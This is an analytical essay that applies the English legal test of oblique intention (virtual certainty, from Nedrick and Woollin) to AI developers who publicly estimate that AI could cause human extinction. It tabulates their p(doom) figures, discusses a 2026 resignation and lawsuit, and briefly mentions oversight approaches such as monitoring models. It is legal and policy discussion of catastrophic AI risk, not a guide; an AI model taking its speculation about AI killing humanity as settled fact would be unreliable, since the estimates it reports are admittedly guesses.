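# Oblique intention and AI developers who expect catastrophe

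## The English test and the question it raises about AI developers

In English criminal law, a person can intend a death that he does not want. A jury may find that he intended it if the death was virtually certain to follow from his act and he knew this when he acted. Lawyers call this oblique intention. Judges settled the test for it in two murder appeals, in 1986 and 1998. In each, a man had done something plainly dangerous for a reason other than killing.

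A similar doubt arises about some developers of the most capable AI systems, meaning the individuals who lead or do the work, not the companies. These developers say in public that their work may kill everyone, and they continue it. Do they intend that outcome, or only risk it?

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, write that hundreds of leading scientists, developers and other public figures have warned of human extinction as a possible result of AI. Outsiders often find this hard to believe, and the blogger Sean Goedecke lists their explanations for the warnings: a publicity campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to push up share prices. Goedecke himself says that many AI researchers seriously believe in this risk and have been writing about it since the mid-2000s. Whether a particular developer is sincere matters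 because the English test depends on what that person actually thought.

The usual shorthand for such a belief is p(doom), which Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People's figures differ in whether they cover only extinction or also the collapse of civilisation, and in the period they cover.

### Four states of mind

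The "fault element" of an offence is the state of mind that the prosecution must prove. In *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, ranks the main fault elements from most to least blameworthy: intention, recklessness and negligence. Intention can be direct or oblique, so there are four states of mind in all. A man reversing a van out of a shared driveway, where a neighbour's bicycle may be lying, can illustrate each of them.

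Suppose first that he dislikes the neighbour and reverses over the bicycle in order to wreck it. This is direct intention, because he acts in order to bring the result about. It would still be direct intention if he wrecked the bicycle only to start a quarrel, since the damage would be his means. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the official guidance for judges directing juries, states explicitly that the chances of success make no difference. If he threw a brick at the bicycle from an upstairs window, expecting to miss, he would still intend to hit it.

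Now suppose that he only wants to get to work. He sees in the mirror that the bicycle is lying flat behind the rear wheel, knows that the van will crush it, and reverses anyway. He isn't trying to damage the bicycle and would be delighted if it survived, but because he knows it won't, a jury could find oblique intention. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025) gives a lethal example, in which someone pushes another person off a high cliff without aiming to kill them.

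In the third version he has not seen a bicycle, but he knows that the children often leave one behind the van, realises that it may be there this morning, and reverses without looking. He is reckless under the definition in the Judicial College's guidance, which comes from a 2003 House of Lords decision. A person is reckless if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances known to him. If the driver were rushing a choking child to hospital, a jury might well think the same risk reasonable, and then he would not be reckless.

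Finally, the driver may never think of a bicycle, although a careful driver would have looked. This is negligence, because he has fallen below the standard expected of him without knowingly taking a risk.

A developer who warns of extinction has not overlooked the danger. Developers also don't build AI in order to cause extinction, leaving aside any who would welcome it. The remaining question is whether they act with oblique intention or recklessness. The van driver moves from recklessness to oblique intention when he goes from knowing that the bicycle may be under the wheel to knowing that it is.

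### What murder requires

The difference matters little for a bicycle, but for a killing it can determine whether the crime is murder or manslaughter. The Law Commission summarises murder as an unlawful killing with the intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious physical or psychiatric harm. A judge must pass a life sentence for murder, but may pass a lesser sentence for manslaughter, which covers other unlawful killings.

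Under the second kind of intention, someone who means only to break a man's legs but kills him is guilty of murder in English law. The Law Commission has proposed dividing the offence, so that killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder and killing with intent to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder. The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for the final report.

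### A fire and a thrown child

Ransford Nedrick had a grudge against a woman named Viola Foreshaw and had threatened to "burn her out". In the early hours of 15 July 1984 he went to her house, poured paraffin through the letterbox and onto the front door, and set it alight without warning. The house burned down, and her 12-year-old son, Lloyd, died. Nedrick eventually told the police that he had not wanted anyone to die and had done it "just to wake her up and frighten her". At his trial he denied starting the fire.

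The trial judge told the jury that Nedrick was guilty of murder if he knew it was "highly probable" that the fire would cause serious injury to somebody inside, even if he did not want this to happen. The jury convicted him by a majority. In *R v Nedrick* (1986), the Court of Appeal replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter and the life sentence with fifteen years' imprisonment. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, held that the judge had been wrong to treat foreseeing a consequence as the same as intending it. He did not blame the judge, because the House of Lords, then the highest court, did not publish the decisions that exposed the mistake until after the trial.

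To give trial judges usable wording, Lord Lane also suggested explaining to juries that people can intend what they do not desire. He borrowed an illustration from one of those House of Lords decisions. At London Airport, a man escaping pursuit boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. Manchester is the last place he wants to be, yet he clearly intends to travel there. For the rare cases in which simply asking the jury about intention would not be enough, Lord Lane wrote a model direction that set the required foresight at virtual certainty.

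Twelve years later the House of Lords had to decide whether to keep it. Stephen Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son, so the case depended on what he had foreseen.

The judge gave the jury Lord Lane's direction. The next day he put the matter differently, telling them they could find that Woollin intended serious injury if he must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of it. The jury convicted him of murder. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords quashed the conviction and substituted manslaughter.

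Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, explained that a person can recognise a substantial risk of a result without thinking it anywhere near certain. By referring to a substantial risk, the judge had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness", and so between murder and manslaughter. The correct direction he had given the day before did not cure the error, because the jury could not tell which of the two directions to follow. Lord Steyn did not think the evidence was strong enough for the mistake to be overlooked.

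An AI developer who assigns a serious probability to extinction has, on the face of it, admitted to foreseeing a substantial risk. The trial judge in Woollin told the jury that such foresight was enough for murder, but the House of Lords held that it was not.

The Court of Appeal had upheld Woollin's conviction because it thought that judges needed to refer to virtual certainty only when the evidence of intention was limited to the defendant's actions and their consequences, and that they could otherwise use looser wording. Developers leave a great deal of other evidence in interviews, essays and testimony, so on that view a jury might have convicted them on a lower degree of foresight. Lord Steyn rejected the distinction because the threshold would then depend on what evidence happened to be available in each trial.

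Lord Steyn also accepted that the high threshold has a drawback. If a terrorist's bomb kills a member of the disposal team, the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, so the test may rule out murder. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because a manslaughter conviction can still bring a life sentence. Lord Hope, who agreed in the result, added that murder might remain open in some such cases.

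### The direction and its parts

Under the amended Woollin direction, jurors are "not entitled to find the necessary intention" unless they feel sure that the defendant's actions made death or serious bodily harm "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that the defendant appreciated this.

The House of Lords amended Lord Lane's direction by replacing "infer" with "find". Three academic lawyers had objected that "infer" made the direction less clear. To infer intention is to reason from what the defendant foresaw to a separate fact, what he intended. "Find" suggests this step less strongly. The House of Lords made the change for clarity, but lawyers still dispute whether it changed the substance.

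The Judicial College has turned the direction into written questions for a jury, using facts very like Nedrick's. The jurors first decide whether the defendant was trying to kill or seriously injure someone. They continue only if they are not sure that he was, asking whether such harm was virtually certain, whether he realised it, and whether, given those answers, he intended it. A "no" to any of these later questions means he is not guilty of murder.

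For anyone who wants to apply the direction outside a courtroom, it helps to separate five parts.

1. The result. It must be death or really serious harm. Extinction would of course include both, but the direction does not depend on anything on that scale, and a collapse of civilisation that left survivors would hardly spare people serious harm either.

2. Its virtual certainty in fact. Jurors must be sure that the harm really was going to follow unless something unexpected happened, whatever the defendant believed about it. The Judicial College advises judges not to soften the phrase to "high probability" or even "very high probability". A developer's p(doom) does not settle this part, because it is an opinion. Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

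3. Its arising from the defendant's actions. Nedrick lit the fire himself and Woollin threw the child. A developer is one of many people working on a system, at one of several companies, and the feared harm would come through the later behaviour of a machine.

4. The defendant's appreciation of that certainty. It is not enough that a sensible person would have seen the result coming. A House of Lords decision of 1960 had allowed juries to attribute a reasonable person's foresight to the defendant, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. This is where p(doom) does count as evidence, since it is the developer's own account of what the developer expects. It can also count in the developer's favour: someone who sincerely thinks catastrophe unlikely has not appreciated that it is virtually certain, even if it is.

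5. The jury's freedom to find intention. Jurors who are sure of everything so far may find that the defendant intended the result. They do not have to. The Law Commission reports a long-standing complaint about this: nobody has specified when a jury should accept that a death was virtually certain and still decline to find intention.

The second and fourth parts are easy to confuse, but either can be met without the other. One man might be convinced that his act will kill when it probably will not, and another might do something certain to kill without noticing the danger. Neither satisfies the direction, although the first might still have a direct intention to kill if killing was his aim.

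### Using the test for AI developers

Judges developed this test for single killings, where a jury considers one past act and one death. The catastrophe that developers describe has not happened, and if it were extinction, no court would remain to try anyone. The test is still useful for judging a state of mind. People disagree about whether someone "really" intends the foreseen harms of a project, and their answers tend to follow their opinion of the project. English judges had to set a standard that juries could apply to defendants they pitied as well as ones they loathed. They tried lower degrees of probability before settling on virtual certainty, and they gave their reasons in public.

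The English test is not a perfect standard. In 2006 the Law Commission called the law of homicide "a rickety structure set upon shaky foundations", a phrase it repeats in its current review. Lord Steyn confined his analysis to murder and said that "intent" need not mean precisely the same thing throughout the criminal law. The Judicial College observes that courts nevertheless appear to apply the test to other crimes. That gives some support to treating it as a general account of when foresight can count as intention, though less than a ruling to that effect would.

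As of December 2026, no court is known to have tried an AI developer under the Woollin direction. The nearest events are American and concern harm that has already occurred. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who disclaims legal training, mentions that Florida's Attorney General is criminally investigating OpenAI after a gunman used ChatGPT to help plot a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. The post also suggests that a case about future catastrophe would be hard to make under American laws against recklessly endangering life, because courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people.

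A further obstacle, according to an article at Just Security, is that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields its makers where an offence requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully. That argument is strongest when the harm surprised the developer. It is weaker for a developer who has publicly predicted the harm for years, though predicting that something may happen falls well short of knowing that it will.

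## What developers have said, and what it shows they foresee

The fourth part of the direction concerns what the defendant himself appreciated when he acted. Jurors in Nedrick and Woollin had little evidence of what each man had foreseen except the event and his own account of it. AI developers have described their expectations in advance, and many have put percentages on them.

People often repeat these percentages, including those from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, without saying what they are estimates of. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate of a 10–25% chance of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists alongside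 other people's estimates of extinction. Neither phrase mentions extinction or a date. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), he contrasted the 25% with a 75% chance that AI's future goes well, so the 25% must include every outcome he would not call good.

The table lists estimates by people who build leading AI systems or used to, including three who gave no number.

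| Date | Who | Estimate | What it covers | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 5–50% | Extinction soon after human-level AI | Written answers on LessWrong |
| July 2023 | Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, now at Anthropic | 10–90% | "Doom", with no definition or period attached | Press article |
| October 2023 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation; no period | Podcast |
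| February 2024 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Above zero | "Doom"; no period | Podcast |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX | 10–20% | The end of humanity; no period | Conference |
| June 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | 10–20%, or over 50% before allowing for other people's views | Existential catastrophe; no period | Public question session |
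| July 2025 | Benjamin Mann, co-founder of Anthropic | 0–10% | Existential or extremely bad outcome | Podcast |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no period | Interview with Axios |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Above zero | "Doom"; no period | Video interview |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | "Non-zero" | Everyone on the planet killed | Oxford lecture |
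| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | All humans killed within ten years | Post on X |
| October 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 50% | "Doom", if someone creates superintelligence | Post on X |

Some of these statements are poor evidence of what the person thinks now. People still cite Legg's range, sometimes dating it to 2025, but he gave it when DeepMind was less than a year old. Clark's remark, reported by NDTV, commits him to very little, since anyone who thinks extinction is possible could call the chance "non-zero".

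How an estimate defines catastrophe can matter more than its date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), at 46%. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of most people dying in that period at about 20%. The lower figure is more relevant to murder, which requires an intention to kill or cause really serious harm. By the same reasoning, Hubinger's "over 10%" is a more serious statement than Amodei's 25%, because it covers only the death of everyone within a decade.

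### Who is nearly certain

A few people put the probability of catastrophe at 90% or more. Axios reports Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's as more than 95%. Max Tegmark has said over 90%, and Connor Leahy has said 90% or more.

None of the four builds frontier systems, the most capable of the day. Yampolskiy is an academic who studies AI safety. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues against building superintelligence at all. Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk. Leahy comes closest because he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that trained language models and gave them away, though commercial laboratories already had stronger ones.

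Two former employees of AI companies gave slightly lower figures in April 2025. David Duvenaud, a professor at Toronto who had led a safety team at Anthropic, gave 85%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, gave 70–80%.

In the published estimates, no one who currently leads or does frontier work puts the overall chance of catastrophe above 90%. Leike's range is 10% to 90%, which mainly reflects uncertainty. Thousands of other employees have published no estimate, and some of them may be far more pessimistic.

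The companies may employ few such people because of who stays. In June 2026, Irving, now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast about a disagreement he had with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to carry over. Irving expected a sharp change once models passed human ability, after which none of the existing evidence would apply. He suspects an "evaporative cooling effect", in which the people who remain at the companies are those with more faith that good behaviour will carry over.

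If he is right, anyone who became certain of disaster would probably leave, or would never have joined. The people whose state of mind comes closest to the fourth part of the direction would then tend not to be doing the act. More insiders could hold a conditional belief. Christiano, for example, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment.

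### The exchange of September 2026

The most direct evidence about current developers comes from a resignation. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had worked on training models there and, before that, at OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake.

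Coxon also wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, as quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence and that it was not clear one was on the way. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising models that may become more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. *Why did this AI doomer moment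 break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

When Hubinger admitted that there is no plan, he was talking about systems that do not yet exist. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he rates the risk from existing models as "low". A prosecutor would still emphasize the admission, because someone who builds a dangerous thing with no known way to control it sounds close to someone who knows what will happen.

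The companies also have methods, although they have no plan that anyone can show will work. Irving described three to Reed: training a model to have good character, using models to help supervise other models, and monitoring them closely for bad behaviour. He thinks the combination "could work" but finds it "very dicey", because all the evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent. A person can hold that view without thinking failure is likely.

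Hubinger's "more than 10%" is also, strictly, only a lower bound, consistent with both 12% and 95%. Most readers took it to mean somewhat above 10%, which is the natural reading, but a court interested in what he appreciated would have to ask him.

### Whether they mean it

These statements are evidence of foresight only if the speakers believe them. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing", since it came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

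Coxon's finances count against the charge in his case. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he isn't wholly disinterested. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which would be an odd concession if he were trying to make the story as alarming as possible.

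A resignation shows what the person who resigned believed, but the question here is about those who stayed, and the evidence about them is thinner. Hubinger and Marks wrote under their own names, and they probably weren't trying to sell shares by telling the public that their employer has no plan for its central problem. Lichtenberg mentions an earlier, larger group of more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Some may have signed out of loyalty or for appearances, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

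Some of the warnings also came before the commercial motive. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Coxon accused senior staff of saying too little. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Marks wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". VandeHei and Allen had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them "increasingly spooked".

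If that is accurate, the figures in the table may be lower than some leaders' private estimates. Under the Woollin direction, a private view would count for more than a public one, so a prosecutor would want internal messages. However, Coxon gave no names or numbers, and a leader's concern does not show what probability they assign to catastrophe. An executive who says 25% in public but believes 50% in private has misled people badly, but still does not think catastrophe is more likely than not.

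### What a percentage shows about a belief

People can sincerely give a probability that only loosely reflects what they think. Hinton, whose work laid the foundations of modern AI, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported in its guide to p(doom). In 2024 he gave two figures himself. Judging only by his own reasoning, he put the risk above 50%, but he lowered it to 10–20% to allow for the fact that other well-informed people were less worried. Both figures are honest, and it isn't obvious which a jury should treat as what he "appreciated".

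Critics of p(doom) suggest treating it as a social signal, a way to show membership of a circle that takes the risk seriously. A researcher who says "10%" may then mean little more than "I've thought about this and it worries me". Axios gives a milder reading, that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. On either reading, the number is weak evidence of a considered forecast but decent evidence that the speaker is aware of a risk, because a person can hardly signal concern about a danger he has never thought of.

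AI researchers' survey answers about extinction risk depend on how the question is asked. The 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, reached 2,778 researchers and asked about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one version asked for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. When the question covered only the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4%.

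The survey also asked about the long-run effect of AI that can outperform humans at every task, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that it would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2022, 48% of 738 researchers did so, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Critics have attacked these polls, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the polls, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers shift with "apparently unimportant framing choices".

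The 2023 survey remains the standard reference. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the same question and used the survey as the human benchmark. A newer poll covered a much narrower group. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks.

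The surveys show that a question's wording can shift a competent person's answer by several percentage points, and that informed people disagree greatly. A developer who knows this has a reason to treat his own estimate as uncertain. But no survey can show what Amodei or Hubinger thinks, and most of the researchers surveyed don't build frontier systems.

Social pressure may also shape these beliefs. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Such a cascade would make a developer's estimate less reliable, but the fourth part concerns only what he believed, and people sincerely believe many things they picked up from colleagues.

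The van driver who sees the bicycle in his mirror has a settled belief that the van is about to crush it, and he would say so without giving a percentage. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 25% is closer to the driver who knows only that the children often leave a bicycle there. Taken at face value, his number means he thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport called Hubinger's post a threat. Someone who makes a threat announces what they mean to do, at least if some condition is met. Hubinger was forecasting a result he works to prevent, and nothing in the post suggests he wants it.

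### The California complaint

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco and asked for an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They allege in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", and they cite the leaders' own statements as support.

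In 2015 Altman said, "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Taken literally, this is the most pessimistic statement on record from anyone who now runs a frontier company, since it puts the chance of the end of the world above 50%. But he added that there would be great companies in the meantime, which makes it sound at least half like a joke. The remark is also eleven years old, and by October 2025 he would say only that the chance was big enough to take seriously.

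The nonprofits use Amodei's 25% figure and add that, according to him, the threat includes a large-scale biological attack. For the attack, they cite a report on a Senate hearing in July 2023, two years before he gave the figure. The two statements are compatible, but a court asking what he had in mind when he said 25% would need to consider them separately. The nonprofits also quote Musk's phrases "summoning the demon" and "civilization destruction", neither of which includes a probability.

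Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement, called an S-1, signed by its chief executive. In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

This is stronger evidence against the charge of hype than any post on X, because a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits. But companies also list remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves from such lawsuits, so a warning there need not mean that anyone expects the event. The sentence also describes how bad an incident would be if it happened, while the Woollin direction concerns whether the defendant knew that the harm would occur.

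The nonprofits do not need to prove an intent to kill or anything like the Woollin state of mind. Theirs is a civil claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment, and rely on both past incidents and possible future ones. The defendants are also companies, whereas the English test requires foresight in one person's mind. The Next Web notes that Hubinger's estimate was personal and not a company forecast.

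On 13 November 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations. Five days later, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reported no ruling, and none is known as of early December.

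## How close to certain the catastrophe must be

A developer's estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe is far below virtual certainty, but English judges have required virtual certainty only since the 1980s. In 1960 they allowed a murder conviction where serious harm was "likely", and in 1974 one judge would have accepted a "serious risk", a standard that would cover nearly every developer who has published an estimate.

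### From "likely" to "virtually certain"

Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich with stolen scaffolding clips in his car when a police constable, Leslie Meehan, told him to pull over. Smith accelerated with Meehan clinging to the car and zigzagged for about 130 yards, until Meehan fell under an oncoming vehicle and died. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960), the House of Lords held that this was murder if a reasonable man would have seen serious harm as the likely result, whatever Smith himself foresaw. The Court of Criminal Appeal had thought that Smith's own foresight mattered, since he had only about ten seconds to realise how dangerous his driving was.

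Under that rule, a developer who believed his system was safe could have been guilty of murder if an ordinary responsible person would have expected disaster. Parliament abolished this part of the decision in 1967, but did not say how likely the defendant himself had to think the result was.

The courts faced the question again in Hyam, decided in 1974. Mrs Hyam feared that her former lover was about to marry a Mrs Booth, so she set fire to Mrs Booth's house at night with petrol. Two of the children inside died. She said she had only wanted to frighten their mother, but the judge told the jury that it was enough if she knew that death or serious harm was "highly probable". The House of Lords upheld her conviction by three to two. One of the majority accepted "highly probable", another thought it enough that she knew such harm was probable, and Lord Hailsham required only that she knew of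 a "serious risk" and had no lawful excuse for taking it.

Eleven years later, in *R v Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords raised the threshold sharply. Alistair Moloney, a soldier on leave, had been drinking with his stepfather when they raced to load their shotguns. Moloney won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he fired from about six feet away, killing him. He said he had not aimed and had thought it was "just a lark". The trial judge told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees will probably happen. The House of Lords rejected that definition and substituted manslaughter for murder. Lord Bridge reviewed the facts of earlier cases and concluded that the probability foreseen "must be little short of overwhelming".

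Lord Bridge also explained what was wrong with "serious risk". A driver overtakes in a narrow country lane and realises there is a serious risk of hitting an oncoming cyclist. If he kills the cyclist, Lord Hailsham's test comes close to making him a murderer.

Unfortunately, Lord Bridge then suggested that judges instead ask juries whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. By "natural" he meant that the result would follow in the ordinary course of events unless something unexpected prevented it. Few jurors would have guessed this, because a natural consequence can also be an improbable one. Pregnancy is a natural consequence of sex, for example, but may be quite unlikely on any one occasion.

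The "natural consequence" questions soon caused trouble. During the miners' strike of 1984–85, two strikers, Hancock and Shankland, pushed a concrete block off a bridge into the path of a taxi taking another miner to work, and killed the driver, David Wilkie. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the passenger. The judge put the questions to the jury, which asked for help with the meaning of intent and then convicted both men of murder. In 1986 the House of Lords upheld the Court of Appeal's decision to reduce the convictions to manslaughter, because the questions did not mention probability. Lord Scarman wanted judges to explain that the more probable a result was, the more likely the defendant was to have foreseen it, and that if he foresaw it, he was more likely to have intended it.

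That explanation gave jurors a sliding scale without a minimum. A developer's estimate of 25% would be some evidence of intention and an estimate of 85% would be stronger evidence, but jurors would have to decide how much was enough. Looking back on this period in Woollin, Lord Steyn imagined a jury asking the judge whether foresight of a "probable" result would do. Some judges answered such questions by saying that "intention" is an ordinary English word, which he thought unhelpful. Lord Lane supplied the missing minimum in Nedrick, less than five months after Hancock.

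### Why the threshold stayed there

Lord Steyn kept the virtual certainty test mainly because it was "simple and clear" and had apparently given trial judges no difficulty in twelve years. Academic lawyers had mostly welcomed it. It also closely resembled the one in the Law Commission's draft criminal code, under which a person had to be aware that a result would occur "in the ordinary course of events". An official committee had already rejected "high probability" in 1980 because it thought a test based on probability would produce uncertain results.

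These are good reasons for having a clear line but weaker reasons for drawing it at virtual certainty, since a line at "more likely than not" would also be clear. The House of Lords did not have to answer that objection in Woollin in 1998, because the prosecution argued that Nedrick conflicted with a statute and with Hancock, but did not argue that virtual certainty was too narrow a test for murder.

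The better argument for a high threshold is that many ordinary activities, such as cycling, expose other people to a risk of death. If foreseeing a serious risk were enough for intention, the most careless people who do these things would be murderers. Requiring virtual certainty limits oblique intention to people who have, in effect, chosen the result along with the act.

### The bomb-disposal officer

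The drawback of that choice is clearest in the terrorist example, whose outcome Lord Steyn accepted as a consequence of his test. Lord Bridge had introduced the example in Moloney, where the House of Lords was discussing a different question, whether murder requires an act "aimed at" someone. He imagined a terrorist who plants a time bomb in a public building and gives enough warning for everyone to leave. The terrorist knows that a disposal squad is virtually certain to try to defuse the bomb. The bomb goes off and kills a member of the squad.

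In this example, the terrorist foresees as virtually certain that someone will try to defuse the bomb, but not that anyone will die, because disposal officers are skilled and may well succeed. The Woollin direction may therefore not allow a jury to convict him of murder, even though he has knowingly put a few people in mortal danger. Lord Steyn quoted Lord Lane's warning, from a parliamentary debate in 1989, that a principle designed for terrorists would produce "corresponding injustices" elsewhere.

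Lord Hailsham was less comfortable with this result. He said in Moloney that he had never meant to excuse this terrorist, whose intention "may well prove to have been obvious". A jury might decide, for example, that he had wanted to kill the officers all along. That would be direct intention, so the jury would not need to ask how probable the death was.

A developer who warns of extinction resembles the terrorist in what he foresees. He makes something he believes to be dangerous, tells the public so, and expects skilled people to try to make it safe, knowing that they may fail. He compares well with the terrorist in that he wants those people to succeed, and he may employ them or be one of them. But the disposal officer chose a dangerous job, whereas most of the people AI might kill have had no say in the matter. These differences affect how much blame each man deserves, but not how likely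 he thought it was that people would die. If the terrorist lacks the foresight needed for murder, so does a developer who thinks catastrophe no more likely than the death of the disposal officer.

Lord Steyn could tolerate the terrorist escaping a murder conviction because manslaughter remained available. That reasoning applies less easily to developers, because training an AI model is ordinarily lawful, whereas planting a bomb is a serious crime even if nobody dies. A developer who lacks intention has not necessarily committed a lesser offence.

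### Whether virtual certainty has a number

No English court seems to have put a percentage on virtual certainty, and academic writers do not appear to have settled on one. In Moloney, Lord Bridge said it was "impossible to define degrees of probability" in precise or scientific terms across the endless variety of human affairs. He quoted an earlier judge, Lord Reid, who thought it neither practicable nor reasonable to "draw a line at extreme probability". Lord Bridge used this to argue against any rule that equates foresight above a certain level with intention. The following year, the court in Nedrick did draw a line at extreme probability, but in words rather than figures.

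English judges disagree about how far they should use probability. In *Re A*, the court told judges to avoid the laws of probability when finding facts and dismissed talk of the probability of a past event as "pseudo-mathematics". Hunt and Mostyn (2019) replied that two earlier judgments had used probability carefully and usefully.

Lawyers have been more willing to put numbers on standards of proof, which set how confident a court must be in its findings. A civil claim succeeds if it is more likely than not, meaning a probability over 50%. According to a speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2023), another civil test, used for temporary injunctions, has been put at roughly 25%. Dhami reports that some researchers equate the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, with a probability of 90%.

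The 0.9 applies to the standard of proof, which is how sure the jurors must be, and should not be reused for virtual certainty, which is part of what they must be sure of. A jury could be completely sure that a developer believed there was a 25% chance of catastrophe, perhaps because he had said so under oath, but that belief would not satisfy the direction.

The best clue to how probable a virtually certain outcome must be is Lord Bridge's example of a man who boards a plane for Manchester to escape pursuit. Lord Bridge said the possibility that engine trouble might divert the plane to Luton "does not affect the matter", because arrival in Manchester is still a "moral certainty". Airlines divert only a few flights in every thousand. If the example is a fair guide, an outcome can be virtually certain despite a known chance of failure of that size, which would put virtual certainty somewhere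 above 99%. This is an inference from one illustration, and Lord Bridge was not trying to set a numerical threshold.

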